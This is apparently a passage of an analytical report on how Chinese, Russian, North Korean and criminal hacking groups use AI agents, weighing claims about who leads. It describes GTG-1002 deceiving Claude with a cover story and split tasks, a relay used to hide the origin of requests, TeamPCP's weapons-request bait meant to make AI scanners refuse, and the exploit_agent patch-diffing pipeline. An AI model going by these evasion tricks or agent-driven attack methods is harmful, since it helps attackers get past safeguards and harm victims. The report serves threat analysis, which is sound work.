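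In August the security company Bitdefender described a Chinese espionage group that had used AI to expand its collection of malware. Uren (2026) argues in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* that if other groups do the same, investigators will find it much harder to tell which attacks came from the same group. GTIG, for example, linked UNC6508's break-ins partly through INFINITERED. A group that could easily write new malware for every victim would not leave that connection.

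### Hosted and local models as designs for an attack

Google suspects UNC6508 of installing AI models in its victims' clouds. GTG-1002 instead used Claude, which ran on Anthropic's servers and acted inside the victims' networks through the hackers' tools.

| Case | Where the model ran | Who could see the requests | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | Anthropic detected it |
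| GTG-10007 | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | Anthropic identified it |
| Zhuhai operator | DeepSeek's servers, for the main agent | DeepSeek | The agent exposed the operator's files |
| Taiwan attack | Unknown | Unknown | Taiwan detected the attack; Dream found the attackers' files |
| UNC6508 (suspected) | Victims' clouds | The victims, by examining the machines | Not stated |

The Taiwan row has gaps because Dream recovered the framework but could not tell which model was used with it, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. Both Hermes and OpenClaw can work with a hosted model or a local one.

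A hosted model is usually more capable than one the operators run themselves, and it can handle many agents at once. GTG-1002's framework sent several requests a second. A medium-sized model on two borrowed GPUs would probably struggle to keep up if many of those requests included long scan results or stolen files.

In return, the hackers have to deceive the model and avoid the company's attention, which is largely why GTG-1002 needed to use a cover story and divide up its jobs. A group using an open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests could describe the whole attack openly.

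The company hosting the model can also cut off the operators' access. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A ban can stop the AI work against every target at once, whereas a victim who deletes a local model stops only the copy in that network.

Banning hackers from an AI model does not remove them from networks they have already entered. GTG-1002's framework had saved detailed notes on passwords, security flaws and stolen data, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. The hackers could have continued by hand or connected the framework to another model. Only the victims could shut the hackers out, so Anthropic's warnings to victims mattered as much as its bans.

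The safeguards on a hosted model also depend on the company that hosts it. The Zhuhai operator used DeepSeek's own service, though it might have run a model privately, since DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models. Unit 42 thinks the operator chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. The operator also tried Western tools through a relay that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, the company had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. Unit 42 mentions no similar action by DeepSeek.

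## Do Chinese groups lead in using AI agents?

China-linked groups outnumber those of any other country in accounts of Google's September report, but they did not make the most advanced use of AI agents. The report's main example of agents attacking real targets was a criminal campaign. In November, Google described what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, and attributed it to Russian-speaking hackers.

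### Who says China leads?

The impression that Chinese groups lead comes mostly from headlines. NBC News, International Business Times and Ticong all mentioned Chinese hackers in their headlines about the September report. SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News instead led their headlines with the theft of credentials in under six hours.

The articles themselves make weaker claims. SiliconANGLE, SecurityWeek and CyberInsider do not rank countries, and International Business Times writes only that Chinese espionage groups were "among" those involved. Gizmodo quotes GTIG on how "threat actors" in general had changed their use of AI over the previous quarter.

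Stronger statements about Chinese hackers don't compare countries' use of agents. In September 2025 Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Google's Mandiant consulting business, called UNC5221 "the most prevalent adversary in the US over the past several years", according to Bloomberg Government. He was judging the frequency, severity and complexity of the group's attacks rather than its use of AI.

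Two months later, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that Anthropic had found what it called the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack. The suspected attackers were Chinese state hackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002. They were the first group publicly known to have carried out such an attack, but other hackers have had a year to catch up.

In May 2026, GTIG said that groups associated with China and North Korea were showing significant interest in using AI to find software flaws and develop exploits, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*.

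A lead could mean more groups, bolder plans, greater skill or better results, and the evidence differs for each.

### The six-hour campaign

The criminal campaign took place in the second quarter of 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, Mandiant traced it to a suspected financially motivated attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud. The attacker's AI agents had playbooks, stored as ordinary text files, for scanning for targets and collecting credentials.

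International Business Times writes that the agents researched software flaws, scanned infrastructure and carried out targeted attacks. The credentials belonged to third parties, according to CyberInsider, so the breached organisation seems to have served mainly as a base for attacking others.

SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider give the number of stolen credentials only as "thousands". Even 2,000 in six hours would be more than five a minute, which is too fast for a person working by hand but not for an ordinary script. The agents probably saved the time a programmer would have spent writing the script and fixing it whenever it failed. This fits GTIG's view, reported by CyberInsider, that the campaign mattered for its speed and independence rather than its techniques.

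It is unclear whether the six hours included the first break-in. SiliconANGLE describes the break-in as an earlier step, while International Business Times mentions it in the same sentence as the time limit. If the attacker was already inside the cloud when the six hours began, the whole operation took longer than the six hours reported in headlines.

The figure of more than 23,800 stolen secrets probably comes from the Recon server rather than this campaign. Recon became a working dashboard that could sort the secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services, and check whether they were valid.

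If all the secrets had come from the six-hour campaign, the agents would have collected at least 66 a minute. CyberInsider says only that GTIG discovered the server separately, so the same attacker could still have run both operations. CyberInsider doesn't name Recon's owner or link the server to a country.

### Was TeamPCP behind it?

SecurityWeek is probably mistaken in attributing the six-hour campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780. The Google sentence it quotes refers only to "the threat actor". SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News leave the attacker unnamed and describe TeamPCP's activities separately.

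John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, also seems to distinguish the two. He told SiliconANGLE that the six-hour campaign was an example of criminals choosing speed, then described TeamPCP as part of a newer category of groups that attack companies' AI systems.

TeamPCP is better known for planting malicious code in ready-made software components that programmers download. Since March 2026 it has done this on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. Its malware steals credentials and hides files in folders that belong to AI coding tools. Some samples include extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make AI security scanners refuse to examine the file, according to SiliconANGLE.

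The Hacker News reports that TeamPCP sells what it steals or works with extortion groups. It would have had a use for thousands of credentials, which may be why SecurityWeek linked it to the campaign.

Nothing in the coverage links the campaign to China, whichever account is right. The *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, mentions the arrest of two alleged TeamPCP members in Australia.

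Criminals also appear to have been ahead in using AI to exploit software flaws. In May, Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reported that several prominent cybercrime groups had worked together on a flaw in an open-source system. The flaw let them get around two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity many services require at login. Axios writes that criminals may have used AI to discover the flaw and to turn it into an attack. Larsen, in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, says only that GTIG believes AI helped develop the exploit.

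### Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups

The Iranian and North Korean groups in SecurityWeek's account used AI more as Basin Castle did than as an agent. Calanque Ion, an Iran-backed group also known as APT42, used Gemini and other AI tools to find targets' email addresses, research them from public sources and translate messages meant to trick them. Midnight Neptune, a group linked to North Korea, used AI at many stages of its cryptocurrency thefts. SecurityWeek does not report that either group let a model choose and carry out the steps of an attack.

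North Korean groups have gone further in other ways. APT45 has analysed known flaws in bulk, and Kimsuky has used local AI tools. Chinese groups are therefore not the only ones using local models, though Kimsuky is not known to have installed its models in victims' clouds.

Russia's best-known example is malware from APT28 that Google reported in November 2025. The malware queried a language model and used its output during a live attack, though this does not make it an agent. The Chinese groups in Google's report that month mainly asked a chatbot for help and did the hacking themselves.

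Espionage with agents is not limited to these four countries either, as the Kazakhstan-linked group that used Hermes and DeepSeek shows.

### exploit_agent and the November report

Otto describes exploit_agent, the centrepiece of Google's November report, as a system of several AI agents that watches for security updates to widely used software. It works in four steps:

1. It compares the program's code before and after the update.
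2. It works out from the changes what flaw the maker has fixed.
3. It writes an exploit for that flaw.
4. It runs the exploit automatically.

The method works because many people install updates late. Suppose a company fixes its website software on Monday. An attacker can compare the new version with the old one to see which lines were dangerous, then target anyone still running the old version on Wednesday. Hackers have long done this by hand. With exploit_agent, they could do it continuously and without an expert for each program.

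Investigators also found scripts for exploring a victim's internal network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. Stolen data on the hackers' server appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto doesn't say how many sites the hackers got into.

Google didn't name a group or state. It attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on Russian comments in the code, including an instruction to put access keys in a settings file rather than in a chat. A coding chatbot could have written that instruction, since it resembles the advice such tools give about passwords, but the chatbot's user probably read Russian. The comments reveal about as much about the operator as a Chinese-language prompt would, and they don't connect the attack with the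 Russian government.

Google called this the first time hackers had automated both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop". The phrase describes how the attack ran, but people still had to build the system, supply its access keys and decide to use it.

Otto briefly mentions a China-linked group in the November report that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. The group could be one of those from September or a new one. The article does not describe a victim or a finished version of the framework.

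Google also saw the open-source frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI used in activity targeting an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Otto does not say who was using them. An aerospace company is an obvious target for spies and could also attract criminals, who extort companies with valuable designs. The frameworks don't identify the users either, because anyone can download them.

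Google has a commercial interest in how readers understand these findings. On the day of the November report, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini against automated attacks. That interest is a reason to be careful with phrases such as "critical inflection point", though it does not make the findings false.

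### Which September statements did November overtake?

The broad statement in SiliconANGLE's and Morris's articles, that Google had seen no fully automated attacks on real targets, no longer holds.

CyberInsider's narrower claim, about pipelines that both find and exploit zero-days, probably still holds. Otto describes exploit_agent as starting from a maker's update, so the maker already knows about the flaw and it is no longer a zero-day.

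Google did not tie exploit_agent to a state, so the November report does not add a government operation run entirely by AI agents.

The September statements may have been accurate when Google made them, since Otto does not give a date for the attacks on French websites.

### Competing "firsts"

Google's claim about exploit_agent is one of several that place one group ahead of all others, but these claims are based on different definitions of automation.

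| Case | Who | What sources called a first | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Suspected Chinese state hackers | Documented case of a fully automated attack | Chose targets and approved important steps |
| Two-factor flaw, reported May 2026 | Several criminal groups | Known zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI | Worked together on the attack |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | Fully autonomous attack on government agencies | Dream and Taiwan's government give different accounts |
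| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Russian-speaking hackers | AI attack with no person involved at any stage | Built and supplied the system |

If cases with a few minutes of human approval count, a suspected Chinese group was first. If they don't, the first was either the unattributed attack on Taiwan or exploit_agent, depending on how much of the work people did in the Taiwan attack. The order in which cases became public also depends on who was caught first.

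### Number, ambition, skill and results

China probably leads in the number of groups using AI. Google counted more than 20 China-backed groups using Gemini in 2024, roughly as many as Iran, North Korea and Russia had combined. The September coverage describes five China-linked groups, while SecurityWeek names one from Iran and one from North Korea.

China may have more groups using AI simply because it has more hacking groups, so a higher count doesn't show that Chinese groups are keener on AI. For example, if Google tracked 60 Chinese groups and ten Russian ones, and 20 of the Chinese groups and three of the Russian ones used AI, the share would be about a third in both countries. The count will also become less useful if, as Hultquist assumes, every hacking group now uses AI in some way.

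Counting the Chinese groups that use agents is harder, mainly because it is unclear which operators qualify. Investigators have linked China to at least two groups known to have used agents against real targets, GTG-1002 and the group in Google's May report that used Hexstrike and Strix. Several other known cases involve Chinese speakers with no proven link to the state.

The security company Hunt.io has reported two more such operations. In July it described a Chinese-speaking operator who had used Claude Code and DeepSeek in intrusions across four countries. In September it published *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), about a second campaign that used different tools and had different targets, including the party history archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang.

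A Chinese intelligence agency might well want those archives, but so might a contractor hoping to sell to one. China has a clear lead in published cases if the count includes all Chinese-speaking hackers. The lead is much smaller if the count includes only groups that investigators tie to the state. The same rule should apply to the Russian-speaking hackers behind exploit_agent.

Among governments, at least, there is strong evidence of China's ambition to develop AI agents. Google's September report described two automation projects, and in November Google again found a China-linked group building a framework. SecurityWeek writes that various state groups were keen to develop offensive agents, but its only example is Chinese.

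Plans like these aren't evidence of skill. The testing framework got no further than an attempt, and in Google's November account, a China-linked group was still building while Russian speakers were already attacking. But GTG-1002 had used a working framework inside victims' networks a year earlier, so the September and November cases may not represent the best Chinese groups.

The amount of activity is also a poor measure of skill. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a programming language used for many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting them would have overstated the attackers' capability.

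UNC6508, by contrast, shows that a group can be very good at hacking and have little need for an AI agent. It wrote malware for a specialised medical application and stayed in a university's network for about two years, with no known help from AI.

Results are the hardest to compare. The six-hour campaign produced thousands of credentials, while GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. A single set of government documents could be worth more to an intelligence agency than all those credentials, but a criminal might find it hard to sell. Criminals have the largest published totals from agents, but that doesn't mean they have used agents most successfully.

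### How the evidence could mislead

Google sees its own products and customers best, and Anthropic sees misuse of Claude. Neither company sees a Chinese group's use of DeepSeek's service or a private model unless the group leaves evidence elsewhere.

The two companies' choice of cases also affects any ranking. Google's main naming categories cover China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and criminals. An American or European intelligence agency that used agents would probably not appear in its reports. A ranking based on those reports therefore covers criminals and rivals of the United States, and leaves out some of the world's most capable hackers.

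Quiet groups such as UNC5221 and UNC6508 are harder to count than noisy ones. If a criminal and a spy both start using an agent in April 2026, a September report can include the criminal who sets off alarms that week, but it will miss the spy who stays hidden for 14 months, until June 2027.

This delay probably makes Chinese espionage groups look further behind than they are. Careless operators, such as the one in Zhuhai, have the opposite effect because they add to the published Chinese cases.

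Criminals and spies also want different things from an agent. In September Hultquist predicted that criminals would favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". Someone who steals credentials needs only enough time to use or sell them. Speed also matters to whoever runs exploit_agent, because the attack stops working on a website once its owner installs the update.

An espionage group that wants to read an organisation's email for years has more to lose from an AI agent that is easy to detect. The small number of agents seen among Chinese espionage groups could therefore mean that they cannot build good ones, have chosen not to use them, or use them carefully.

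The difference has exceptions. GTG-1002's framework made thousands of requests and attacked many organisations, and its operators evidently thought the scale was worth the risk. North Korean groups mix the two motives, since they steal cryptocurrency for a government. Midnight Neptune may have as much reason as any criminal gang to want a faster attack.
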